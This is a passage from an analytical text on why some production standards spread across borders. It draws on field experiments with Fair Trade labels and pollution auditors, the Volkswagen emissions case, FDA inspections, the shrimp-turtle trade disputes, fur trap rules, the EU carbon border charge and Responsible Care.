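None of the relocations above required any government to loosen a rule. Mexico attracted battery recyclers by keeping its lead limit unchanged, and the United States did not restore its old limit to win them back. American counties that met the national air limits gained factories because their air was already clean, and Texas had never had a carbon cap.

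Some governments later tightened their rules. Reports of lead pollution from recycling plants alarmed Mexicans, and new emission rules for those plants took effect in January 2015. In 2017, a small-business federation said that California's carbon cap was sending jobs to neighbouring states, but legislators extended the cap to 2030 and then, in 2025, to 2045.

Relocation can still weaken protection even if no government repeals a rule. Greenstone notes that before Congress acted in 1970, few states had found it in their interest to regulate polluters strictly. More recently, the same worry about losing industry led California and the EU to give companies free emission allowances. Such concessions are better evidence of regulatory chill than factory moves, because they show what a government gave up for fear of losing production.

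## Field experiments on buyers and auditors

When a battery recycler moves to Mexico, its customers keep buying the same lead, and American inspectors cannot follow it across the border. We cannot tell from the move alone which of these facts kept the American limit from spreading. Researchers have run field experiments on two of the five proposed causes, buyer indifference and costly verification. They change something at randomly chosen shops or factories and compare the results with those elsewhere.

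### Fair Trade labels on coffee

Shoppers can see a shirt's colour before they buy it and learn how well it washes afterwards, but they never learn how the factory treated the people who sewed it. Economists call such features credence attributes because buyers have to take them on trust. As Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira explain in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, a firm that pays for better working conditions can advertise them, but a competitor can make the same claim without paying for them. An independent certifier's label solves this problem if shoppers trust the certifier.

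Shoppers who ignore working conditions may not care about them, or they may care but be unable to tell which products were made under good conditions. Surveys suggest that many do care. In a 1999 American poll, 76 per cent of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it were certified as not made in a sweatshop. The poll may overstate their willingness to pay, because respondents did not have to spend the money and people like to appear generous.

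Hainmueller and colleagues ran an experiment on shoppers' actual purchases at 26 New England stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They chose two certified Fair Trade coffees that the stores sold loose from bins. Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers a minimum price, bans forced and child labour, and restricts hazardous chemicals, so it is a process standard, though a private organisation enforces it.

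The researchers put a Fair Trade label on the two bins in half of the stores, chosen at random. In the other half they used a label of the same size and colour that carried only the coffee's brand name. After four weeks they swapped the labels so that they could compare each store with itself. The brand label helped them rule out the possibility that any new label would have raised sales. Sales of the two coffees were about 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label.

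In a second experiment, both coffees carried a Fair Trade label in every store, but half of the stores at a time charged $1 more per pound. Signs in those stores linked the higher price to Fair Trade.

| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Effect of the Fair Trade label on sales | Effect of charging $1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | +8% | +2% |
| Coffee blend | $10.99 | +13% | −30% |

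Sales responses to temporary discounts in other years suggest that a price rise of this size would normally reduce sales of either coffee by about a third. Sales of the blend fell by roughly that much, and some of its buyers probably switched to the only other coffee at $10.99. Most French Roast buyers paid the extra dollar. The true effect on French Roast sales could plausibly be anywhere from a 13 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, but even a 13 per cent fall would be much smaller than usual.

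These shoppers were not typical. The chain charged high prices and had a reputation for supporting organic farming and social causes. About 90 per cent of the customers surveyed knew what the Fair Trade label meant, compared with 23 per cent of American consumers who recognised it in a 2007 poll. But the researchers raised prices during a severe recession, when people had more reason than usual to save money.

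The Fair Trade standard was also cheap to meet. Certified farmers received about 20 cents a pound above the market price, or roughly 2 per cent of what shoppers paid for the coffee. Before the experiment, the stores charged no more for the two certified coffees than for similar uncertified ones. A retailer can absorb a cost that small, so it is unclear whether shoppers would support a process standard that added 20 or 30 per cent to the price.

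### Labels on clothes and household goods

Two experiments with the clothing company Gap dealt with factories instead of farms. In the first, Hainmueller and Hiscox (*The Socially Conscious Consumer*, 2015) randomly divided 111 of the company's outlet stores into three groups for four weeks in 2010. One group displayed signs about fair and safe working conditions next to three products, another displayed signs about fashion, and the third displayed none.

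The sign about working conditions raised sales of a $130 women's suit by about 14 per cent (range of uncertainty 2 to 26 per cent). It had no detectable effect on sales of $18 yoga trousers or $12 men's T-shirts. Outlet customers are mainly looking for bargains, and they had only the company's word for how it treated workers, so the same message might have raised sales more in other shops or with an independent certificate. The researchers did not raise prices, so the result does not show that anyone would have paid more for the suit.

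The second experiment, reported in *Buying Green* (Hainmueller and Hiscox 2015), is more relevant to factory pollution. It covered 419 ordinary stores and 155 outlets, and tested signs describing a programme to clean the wastewater from laundries that wash denim during manufacturing. The signs raised sales of jeans to women in the ordinary stores by 8 per cent, but had no detectable effect on men or in the outlets. A sign about fashion and quality worked about as well, and that kind of ordinary advertising would cost the company less than treating wastewater.

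An earlier trial, reported in Hiscox and Smyth's *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards*, found that labelled goods could sell better at higher prices. In 2005, an expensive home-furnishings shop in New York put a "Fair and Square" label on one of two brands of candles and one of two brands of towels. At the usual prices, sales of the labelled brands rose by around 10 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. When the shop also raised their prices by 10 or 20 per cent, sales were between 16 and 34 per cent higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

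This evidence is weaker than that from the coffee trial. The researchers did not assign the labels at random, and they could not raise the price of unlabelled goods for comparison. Customers may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. Total sales of candles and towels did not clearly change, so the labelled brands gained mostly by taking sales from other brands.

The unlabelled brands had also assured the shop that their factories met the same labour standards. Sales of their towels fell by about a quarter when the shop labelled the other brand and raised that brand's price. Shoppers were rewarding a label that did not correspond to any difference between the factories. A label can therefore redirect spending without improving anyone's working conditions, unless a certifier gives it only to firms that meet the standard and other firms change how they work to qualify.

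Woloski, Broukhim and colleagues (2011), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards*, also report that labels about certified factories had a "substantial positive effect" on eBay sales of polo shirts. Together, the trials suggest that buyers are not completely indifferent to production methods. But they measured sales rather than individual customers, so they don't show what share of shoppers cared. The clearest gains were in sales of more expensive goods and, for clothing, in sales to women.

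Markets for certified goods were still fairly small when the researchers were writing. Americans spent about $1.4 billion on Fair Trade products in 2011, or less than $5 per person. The Forest Stewardship Council's label covered roughly 5 per cent of world forest production in 2010, and the Marine Stewardship Council's covered about 12 per cent of the wild fish caught for people to eat. Producers could sell everything else without a label. Labels also don't solve the problem of divisible production, since a firm can supply the shoppers who care from its best factory.

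### Whether the results apply to business buyers

None of these trials involved companies buying steel or machine parts. A purchasing manager compares grade, price and delivery, and gets no personal satisfaction from paying more for cleanly made metal. Even clothing brands, whose customers may care about working conditions, can press suppliers in ways that make those conditions worse. In *Social Labeling and Supply Chain Reform*, Nova and Kline (2018) discuss suppliers' complaints that brands demand both better conditions and lower prices. They criticise researchers who treat the complaint as a misunderstanding, because what a brand pays affects what a factory can spend on its workers.

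A business might still pay for clean steel if its customers rewarded it for doing so. In the earlier example, clean steel for 500,000 cars cost a carmaker an extra $10 million a year. If it earns $2,000 on each car, it could recover that cost by selling 5,000 more cars, an increase of 1 per cent. That is smaller than the 10 per cent gain for labelled coffee, but it may be harder to achieve. A coffee buyer chooses between similar bins a few feet apart, while a driver compares price, size, comfort and fuel consumption, and may never think about the steel.

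Many steel buyers have no such customers. Few people choose a flat for its girders or know who made the pipes under their street. Buyer indifference therefore remains a plausible explanation for steel, though no experiment has tested it there. It is a weaker explanation for coffee and clothes, where some shoppers respond when they have the information and the extra cost is small.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

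Labels and laws both depend on someone checking the factory. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, so an auditor who reports high readings may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

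Auditors were supposed to lose their licence if they filed false reports, but few people trusted the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try another arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. Half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes over two years:

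- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers'.

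Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the usual system. The auditors at these plants did not know their readings would be checked. The researchers could then compare both groups of auditors' reports with the engineers' readings.

| Measure | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
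| Dust readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the dust limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors seem to have picked compliant readings that would still look believable. They did this even for some very clean plants, presumably because inventing a compliant reading was cheaper than taking a real one.

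Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives mattered, since the improvement can't be due to replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The experiment doesn't isolate how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Random assignment alone might do little if plants could still bribe whichever auditor they got.

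Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and the dirtiest plants, and a few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced closure notices or disconnection in under 10 per cent of cases, while plants at more than ten times the limit faced them in over 70 per cent. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but did little to make the law more effective against plants slightly over the limit, because the regulator rarely punished them.

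Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 a plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures "far from definitive". The audit fee rose by only about $420. Verification failed under the usual system mainly because the plants controlled the people who checked them. The proposed cause therefore needs restating, because a factory rule may be hard to verify even when measurement is cheap if the factory chooses who measures.

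An importing government or a clothing brand faces the same problem when it relies on auditors hired by foreign suppliers. It could copy the Gujarat reforms, but it would still need access to the plant for unannounced visits, and it would have to threaten to stop buying instead of cutting off electricity as the regulator can. The pollution limits in Gujarat stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the results show that better checking improves compliance with an existing rule. The experiment did not test whether finding a better way to check a rule would lead governments or companies elsewhere to adopt it.

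The new system still had a weakness, because plants knew in advance when the auditors would come. They could run their filters that day or use their boilers less. The auditors could then have reported truthfully on a day that was cleaner than usual.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Manufacturers can do the same with a product. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with defeat devices, in this case software that weakened the pollution controls outside official tests. The software detected a laboratory test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers. The cars met the American limit on nitrogen oxides during the test but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road.

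The cars had been on sale since the 2009 model year, so Volkswagen deceived regulators for about six years, even though the regulators could test any car they liked. The test procedure had to be public and predictable so that carmakers could design for it and compare results, but this also let Volkswagen write software that recognised the test. The company put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including nearly half a million in the United States. Using one design everywhere saves a company money, but it can spread a method of cheating as easily as a cleaner engine.

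The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. They tested three cars in 2013, and the two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. When the engineers published their results in 2014, California's air regulator and the EPA began to investigate. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's tests showed that the updated cars still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. It pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017.

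Volkswagen sold far more of these cars in Europe, where carmakers chose and paid the laboratories that tested new models, much as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors. The EU added on-road tests from 2017. Since 2020, EU rules have also required national governments to test cars already on sale and allowed the European Commission to order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 a car.

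### What outsiders can check

The Volkswagen case shows that inspectors cannot always verify a product standard by examining the product. Examination works best for rules about what a product contains, such as the amount of lead in a phone's solder, which doesn't depend on who tests it or when. An exhaust limit regulates how a car behaves, and software can make a car behave differently in a laboratory, just as a factory can run its filters only on audit days. Inspecting products therefore has much less of an advantage over inspecting factories when the rule concerns behaviour.

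Products are still somewhat easier for outsiders to test than factories. The West Virginia engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars, and they could choose the road, the weather and the day. In Gujarat, the engineers could enter the plants only because the regulator backed them. Outsiders can sometimes measure factory pollution from beyond the fence, as American monitors did with lead near battery recyclers, but they need to be close by.

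Testing one product can also reveal more than visiting one factory. Volkswagen installed the same software in all cars of a given type, so a problem in two test cars pointed to a possible problem in hundreds of thousands. The road tests cost less than $100,000, or about 20 cents for each affected car in the United States. A high pollution reading at one textile plant, by contrast, reveals little about the plant next door. Cars also last, so California's regulator could retest the same models after Volkswagen offered its excuses, whereas the wastewater a plant released last month is no longer there to test.

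These advantages help only if someone uses them. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen, but for years no one with the right equipment tested enough of them on the road to raise the alarm. Regulators also needed the company's cooperation, or access to its software, to prove that the extra pollution was deliberate. Still, a government that suspects a foreign carmaker can buy a car and measure its pollution without the permission it would need to inspect a foreign steelworks.

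## Process standards that spread across borders

Several process standards have crossed borders even though at least one of the five proposed causes should have kept them local, and these exceptions help show which causes matter. Foreign drug factories, for example, admit American inspectors because a factory that refuses cannot sell its medicines in the United States.

### Drug factories

Good manufacturing practice is a set of rules on how a drug factory controls its ingredients, cleans its equipment, trains its staff and records each batch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same rules to foreign factories as to American ones. Its inspectors visit before the agency approves a new drug, routinely afterwards, and when someone reports a problem.

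The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted these visits in GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024).

| Location of plants | Plants subject to inspection, January 2024 | Inspections in 2019 | Inspections in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 592 | 305 | 212 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 90 |
| All foreign countries | 2,763 | 977 | 621 |
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 444 |

In 2023 the FDA carried out about 22 inspections for every 100 plants, both at home and abroad. Distance therefore did not make foreign inspections rarer overall, although Chinese plants received only about 18 per 100. At the overall rate, a typical plant would wait four or five years between inspections.

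Foreign inspections were less thorough, however. The FDA generally gave foreign plants advance notice, and its inspectors relied on interpreters the plant supplied. In 2022 the agency began a trial of inspections with little or no notice. By May 2024 it had started 94 of them in India but only 16 in China. Visa procedures and new Chinese laws on espionage had slowed the work in China, and seven of the nine inspector posts in the FDA's office there were vacant.

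The agency also fell behind during the pandemic. More than 80 per cent of the routine inspections it planned for 2022 were of plants it had never inspected or had not visited in five years, up from 30 per cent in 2020, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*. Vacant inspector posts rose from 25 to 51 between late 2021 and June 2024. In March 2026 the FDA told GAO that it was still trying to fill posts.

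The FDA accepts some inspections by European regulators to save effort. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes such arrangements as transferring authority from the country that buys a product to the country that makes it, on conditions both have agreed to. In the 2025 financial year the FDA relied on 393 inspections by foreign regulators, but none were of plants in China or India (FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*). For those countries it still depended mostly on its own staff, who inspected 218 drug and medical device plants in China and 217 in India.

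Good manufacturing practice has spread widely despite these gaps. At least 56 regulators besides the FDA belong to an international scheme for cooperating on drug inspections. Within a country, though, some factories adopt the standard much sooner than others. India has hundreds of plants that supply the United States, yet in 2025 more than 20 Indian children died after taking a contaminated cough syrup that an Indian company had made for the home market. In 2022 the World Health Organization linked other Indian syrups to the deaths of dozens of children in the Gambia, which had little capacity to inspect foreign factories or test their products. India tightened its manufacturing rules after the deaths in the Gambia, but many small producers were slow to comply.

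The standard spread abroad even though verifying compliance was costly, but the cost affected how well the standard worked. Importing countries that could send inspectors and refuse drugs were supplied by safer factories than those that could not.

### Safety tests in foreign laboratories

A regulator that reads a study of a pesticide's effects on rats can't tell from the report whether the laboratory weighed the rats. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had invented results for many products. The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. They require a laboratory to make one scientist responsible for each study, keep the original data, and have staff who took no part in the study check the work.

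The OECD adopted similar principles in 1981, along with a rule that members must accept each other's safety data. If a laboratory follows the OECD's test methods and good laboratory practice, regulators in other member countries cannot make the company repeat the study, but they can still reach their own decision about the chemical. Each government inspects the laboratories on its own territory, and teams from other countries periodically review how well it does this. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and those that have include India, Singapore and South Africa.

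Companies had a strong reason to support this system. Suppose a cancer study costs $2 million and a company wants to sell a pesticide in ten countries. If each country required a study from its own laboratories, the company would pay $20 million. Even if good laboratory practice makes the study 20 per cent more expensive, a single study accepted by all ten would cost $2.4 million. The OECD has estimated that the system saves governments and companies about €309 million a year.

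Laboratories that sell their services abroad also want their government to join, since foreign regulators may otherwise reject their data. This is close to Vogel's account of car exporters, although this standard concerns how people carry out a test. A clean steelworks offers no comparable saving, because a company does not have to remake the same tonne of steel for each country.

### Tuna, shrimp and trade law

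Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that countries usually accept an exporter's production rules simply by importing its goods. The legal question is when an importing government may stop accepting those rules.

The first major dispute concerned dolphins caught up in tuna fishing. In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing crews would surround the dolphins with nets to catch the tuna. In 1990 the United States banned tuna from Mexico and other countries that allowed this method. Mexico complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the WTO existed. A GATT panel ruled against the ban in 1991, and a second panel did the same in 1994 after a European complaint. Sifonios and Ziegler (2020) explain in *Tuna* that the first ruling meant governments could not justify restricting imports because of how foreigners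 produced them. Neither ruling became binding, because GATT members had to adopt rulings unanimously and the United States refused.

Mexico changed its practices even though it had won its complaint. In September 1991 its government announced a plan to protect dolphins and stopped pressing the case, apparently because it wanted a free trade agreement with the United States. The largest American canners had also promised in 1990 not to buy tuna from boats that netted dolphins. Recorded dolphin deaths in the region fell from more than 130,000 in 1986 to under 4,000 in 1993. A treaty that took effect in 1999, with Mexico and the United States as parties, limited dolphin deaths and required independent observers on boats. It still let crews net dolphins if they released them.

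The WTO took a different view of process standards in a dispute over sea turtles. American law requires shrimp boats in waters with turtles to use turtle excluders, which let turtles escape from the net. In 1989 Congress banned imports of wild shrimp from countries without comparable protection for turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. A WTO panel agreed, arguing that if one country could make imports depend on an exporter's policies, others could impose conflicting demands, and no exporter could satisfy them all.

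*The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case* (Howse, 2002) describes how the WTO's Appellate Body overturned that reasoning in 1998 and held that the ban could qualify under the exception for conserving "exhaustible natural resources". The United States still lost because it had treated the Asian countries differently from countries in the Americas. After the United States changed how it applied the law, the Appellate Body rejected a further challenge from Malaysia in 2001.

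A government can therefore restrict imports based on how foreigners produce them, but only if its measure fits one of the treaty's exceptions, such as those for conservation or animal health, and does not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection. The government should also accept foreign programmes that work as well as its own. The United States, for example, certifies countries whose turtle excluders are "comparable in effectiveness" to American ones and whose governments make a credible effort to enforce their use, according to a 2001 WTO report. IATP, an American trade policy group, reported that the Appellate Body also expected the United States to keep negotiating in good faith for an international agreement on turtles.

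Later disputes about tuna followed the same approach. In 2012 the Appellate Body objected to American rules for "dolphin-safe" labels because they were stricter in the eastern Pacific than elsewhere. The ruling led the United States to extend its process standard to more boats by tightening the rules for other oceans, and the WTO finally upheld the revised rules in 2018.

Since the end of 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can now often prevent a binding ruling by appealing. This weakens the legal limit on process standards, although the losing government may still face retaliation.

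### How far turtle excluders spread

The United States won the right to exclude shrimp, but its standard did not become universal. In 2006, 14 countries had turtle programmes comparable to the American one (Federal Register, *Certifications Pursuant to Section 609 of Public Law 101–162*, 2006). In 2026, 12 were listed, including Mexico, Ecuador and Nigeria (Federal Register, 2026). The United States had suspended Peru in June 2025 because Peru's programme was no longer comparable (Federal Register, 2025).

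Other countries can sell wild shrimp without changing how they fish, because they fish in cold waters with few turtles or use small boats and haul in their nets by hand. Argentina alone supplied 57 per cent of US imports of wild shrimp in 2025. Mexico and Ecuador, which require turtle protection, together supplied about 30 per cent.

India had little to lose by refusing to require turtle excluders, although the devices were also cheap. Srivastava and Ahuja (2002), in *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence*, found that the American ban had a negligible effect on India's shrimp exports. The ban covers only wild shrimp, so India can still sell farmed shrimp to the United States.

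The United States also enforced the ban poorly. It imported about 6.7 million pounds of wild Indian shrimp in 2022, although it had never certified India. By 2025 imports had fallen to 107,000 pounds, according to the Southern Shrimp Alliance's *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026). India's government has meanwhile held 152 events to promote turtle excluders and agreed to help pay for them. The alliance represents American shrimpers, who gain from the ban, but its figures come from official trade data. The figures suggest that India's government began to act when the United States started to turn the shrimp away, about 25 years after the WTO allowed it to.

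The design of an import condition affects whether exporters can divide their production. Howse notes that a rule about individual producers gives those that sell only at home no incentive to comply, while a rule about a whole country's policy may lead that country to export less. American officials have used both. In 1996 an American court ruled that the law barred shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat that caught it had used a turtle excluder. The State Department now makes exceptions for some fisheries, including three in Australia, where it trusts the government's monitoring.

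### Furs from leg-hold traps

A leg-hold trap grips an animal until the trapper comes to kill it. In 1991 the European Community banned these traps within its borders. It also planned to ban furs of 13 species from countries that still allowed the traps, unless those countries met international standards for humane trapping, which did not yet exist. *EC Compliance with WTO Law* (Princen, 2004) uses documents and 39 interviews with officials and lobbyists to trace what followed.

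The ban threatened a large part of the North American fur trade, since more than half the furs passed through Europe at some stage. But the European Commission had opposed the American tuna ban, and it expected to lose a WTO case. The turtle ruling would probably not have saved the fur ban, because sea turtles migrate through the waters of many countries, including the United States, while beavers in Manitoba have little connection with Europe.

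Canada and the United States also had reasons to avoid a formal dispute. A ruling could take years, during which their trappers would lose sales, and neither government wanted to look cruel to animals. So both sides negotiated. The Commission's trade officials gradually took over from its environmental officials, who had been closer to the animal welfare groups, and the Community postponed the ban several times.

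In December 1996 Canada and Russia accepted binding standards for traps. The United States accepted the same standards a year later, but only in a non-binding form. Canada also promised to prohibit leg-hold traps for some species. Animal welfare groups and the European Parliament considered both agreements too weak.

European pressure may have moved Canada further than the United States because Canada's economy is smaller. Canada also had more experience with national trapping standards and had started international work on them in 1987. Vogel and Kagan note that Princen could not separate the effects of market size, trade law and domestic politics. Domestic campaigns may have contributed even to the American changes, because officials began writing voluntary guidelines in 1996 in response to activism in several states. The guidelines programme has since tested more than 130 traps at a cost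 of about $15 million, according to Undark's *In a World That Still Traps Animals, Can Science Limit Suffering?*.

The agreements made verification easier by regulating equipment. Researchers can test a type of trap, and governments can ban the types that fail. Exporting governments then issue certificates for the furs. These certificates do not show whether a trapper used an approved trap or checked it often enough, so they are weaker evidence than an inspection of a drug factory.

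The EU also had trouble applying the standards to itself. According to the European Commission's *Humane trapping standards*, the Commission proposed an EU-wide law in 2004, but the European Parliament rejected it and the Commission withdrew it in 2012. Each member state remains responsible for its own trappers.

European rules on cosmetics went further. In 1993 the Community planned to ban cosmetics tested on animals, including imports. Princen describes how trade officials tried to remove the ban on imports but only delayed it. The full ban took effect in 2013, and India adopted one the next year. Here too, most of the harm to animals in foreign laboratories never reached Europe, although many Europeans objected to it.

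### Europe's carbon charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied in full since January 2026. It makes importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity pay for the greenhouse gases that foreign producers released, just as European producers must pay for theirs. Importers will buy the first certificates in 2027, for goods imported in 2026. The charge is small at first and rises as the EU withdraws free emission allowances from its own companies, a process that ends in 2034.

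Foreign plants do not have to admit inspectors, but the EU uses a plant's actual emissions only if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise the importer pays according to a default figure, which the EU sets high enough that most clean plants are better off with a check. Refusing a check therefore costs a plant money but does not shut it out of the European market. However, the plant chooses and pays its verifier, which risks the problem Gujarat had with its auditors.

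The charge gives exporting governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because the EU deducts any carbon price that a producer has paid at home. Suppose a foreign mill releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160 on each tonne of steel. If the mill's own government sets a carbon price of €30 a tonne, the importer owes only €100, and the other €60 goes to that government.

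The mill may still oppose a carbon price at home. If it makes 2 million tonnes of steel a year and sends 200,000 to Europe, its government would collect €12 million on those exports, money that would otherwise go to the EU. But the mill would pay an extra €108 million on the steel it sells elsewhere, while a carmaker that already builds every car to the strict design would face no such bill. The mill could also reduce the EU charge without cutting emissions by sending Europe only its cleanest steel.

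Several of the EU's trading partners have adopted or expanded carbon prices since the EU agreed on its carbon border charge in 2023. Brazil passed a law to create a carbon market in December 2024, and Turkey passed one in July 2025. China added steel, cement and aluminium to its national carbon market in 2025. Britain and the EU agreed the same year to work towards linking their carbon markets, which would exempt goods traded between them from border charges.

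Turkey is the clearest case of a country pricing carbon in response to the EU's carbon charge on imports, because it sells much of its steel to the EU and its officials have openly linked its carbon market to the charge. But Turkey also hopes to join the EU and has adopted many other European rules. China began testing regional carbon markets in 2013, years before the EU proposed the charge, and Britain already had a carbon price. The charge probably affected the timing and the choice of industries more than the original decision to price carbon. Once importers have begun to pay the charge, a stronger test would be to compare countries that export a lot of steel and cement to Europe with similar countries that do not.

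### Companies with one standard for every plant

Some multinational companies apply the same environmental standard to all their factories, even where local law is weaker. The management scholars Glen Dowell, Stuart Hart and Bernard Yeung studied 89 large American mining and manufacturing companies with operations in poorer countries from 1994 to 1997. More than half reported an internal standard stricter than the law of any country where they operated. These companies had higher stock market values, relative to their assets, than companies that followed weak local rules.

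This suggests that a strict standard need not ruin a company that can legally avoid it. It does not show that the standard raised the company's value, because well-run and profitable companies may find it easier to adopt one. The data also came from companies' own reports of their policies, and their practice could differ. A Tufts University study that Vogel and Kagan cite found that American companies' plants in developing countries were often less protective than their American plants, partly because workers had less experience and local infrastructure was poor. Other researchers found overseas plants with more innovative controls than the American ones.

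A company may choose one standard for all its plants because its engineers can then reuse a single design, or because an accident at one plant could damage its business everywhere. These reasons are strongest when it builds a new plant. Cleaning up an old one costs extra and saves little design work, so divisible production is still a good explanation for why old steelworks keep their local standards.

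Foreign customers sometimes pressed producers to change their processes. European governments and consumers asked for paper made without chlorine, which can create toxic dioxins that mills release into rivers. Hoberg and his colleagues found, in research summarised by Vogel and Kagan, that Canadian mills installed expensive controls as a result, and that British Columbia strengthened its rules. David Sonnenfeld found that campaigns in northern Europe, along with government agencies, also changed how mills in Southeast Asia made pulp and paper. Much of the harm occurred near the mills, so these buyers cared about a process that mainly affected other people.

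### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's voluntary programme for safety and the environment. Canadian companies started it in 1985, soon after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, transporting chemicals safely and talking to their neighbours.

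Ronie Garcia-Johnson's *Exporting Environmentalism* (2000) documents how American multinationals promoted the programme among foreign and domestic chemical companies in Mexico and Brazil, where the national trade associations adopted it in the early 1990s. Measured by adoption, it is one of the most successful process standards, eventually reaching dozens of countries without any government requiring it.

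Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured pollution instead, using the toxic emissions that American chemical plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They compared members of Responsible Care with other companies in the industry. Members did not improve faster, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants for their size and line of business had also been more likely to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent.

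A company could be a member without improving its performance, because the association did not at first require outside inspections and did not expel members for failing to follow the codes. The public could see that a company belonged but not how much each plant had improved. A dirty company therefore gained as much from the association's name as a clean one, and perhaps more, since it had a worse reputation to repair. The American association began to require independent certification in the 2000s, after the period these researchers studied.

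The findings cover American plants, so they do not show how the programme affected pollution in Mexico or Brazil. Companies there may have started with weaker controls and learned more from the codes. But the fact that their trade associations joined is poor evidence that their factories became cleaner.

### How the cases compare with the predictions

The table sets out who could refuse the goods, who checked how producers made them, and where the harm fell.

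| Standard | Who could exclude | Who checked | Who bore the harm | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug manufacture | Importing country's regulator | Its inspectors or a trusted foreign regulator | Patients, including those in the importing country | Widely, but unevenly among plants that serve home markets |
| Laboratory practice | Regulators who use the data | The laboratory's own government, under foreign review | People exposed to the product in any country that approves it | OECD members and several other countries |
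| Dolphin protection | The US government and American canners | Observers on boats | Dolphins in the eastern Pacific | A treaty that includes Mexico |
| Turtle excluders | The US government | Exporting governments, under American review | Turtles that cross borders | 12 certified countries |
| Humane traps | The EU | Exporting governments | Animals in the exporting country | Binding in Canada and Russia, voluntary in the United States |
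| Carbon charge | The EU, by charging for emissions | Accredited verifiers | Everyone | Covers exports to Europe, with an uncertain effect on foreign laws |
| Responsible Care | Nobody | At first, the companies themselves | Mostly workers and neighbours | Dozens of countries, without faster improvement by American members |

Governments spread process standards through import rules even when buyers did not care how goods were made. American shoppers did not need to pay more for turtle-friendly shrimp by choice, because the government kept other shrimp off the market. The carbon charge likewise works whether or not drivers care how the steel in their cars was made. Buyers' concern mattered more where no government could easily act, as with chlorine-free paper, and in such cases it can take the place of an import rule.

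The explanation based on verification costs failed its clearest test, because it alone predicted that rules for drug factories would stay local, and they spread. Those costs still affected what spread. Importers found cheaper ways to check, such as approving a type of trap or relying on the exporter's government, but each left something they could not see. Responsible Care had the weakest checks and the least evidence of improvement. But it also had no power to exclude, so we cannot tell from this case alone which weakness mattered more.

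Trade law influenced import conditions but did not fully determine them. Europe weakened its fur rule because it feared a WTO case, while the United States kept its tuna ban after losing two trade cases. If law had been the main obstacle, many new conditions should have followed the turtle rulings of 1998 and 2001, but the EU did not adopt its carbon charge until 2023. Concern about the climate and about losing industry explains that timing better than a change in trade law does.

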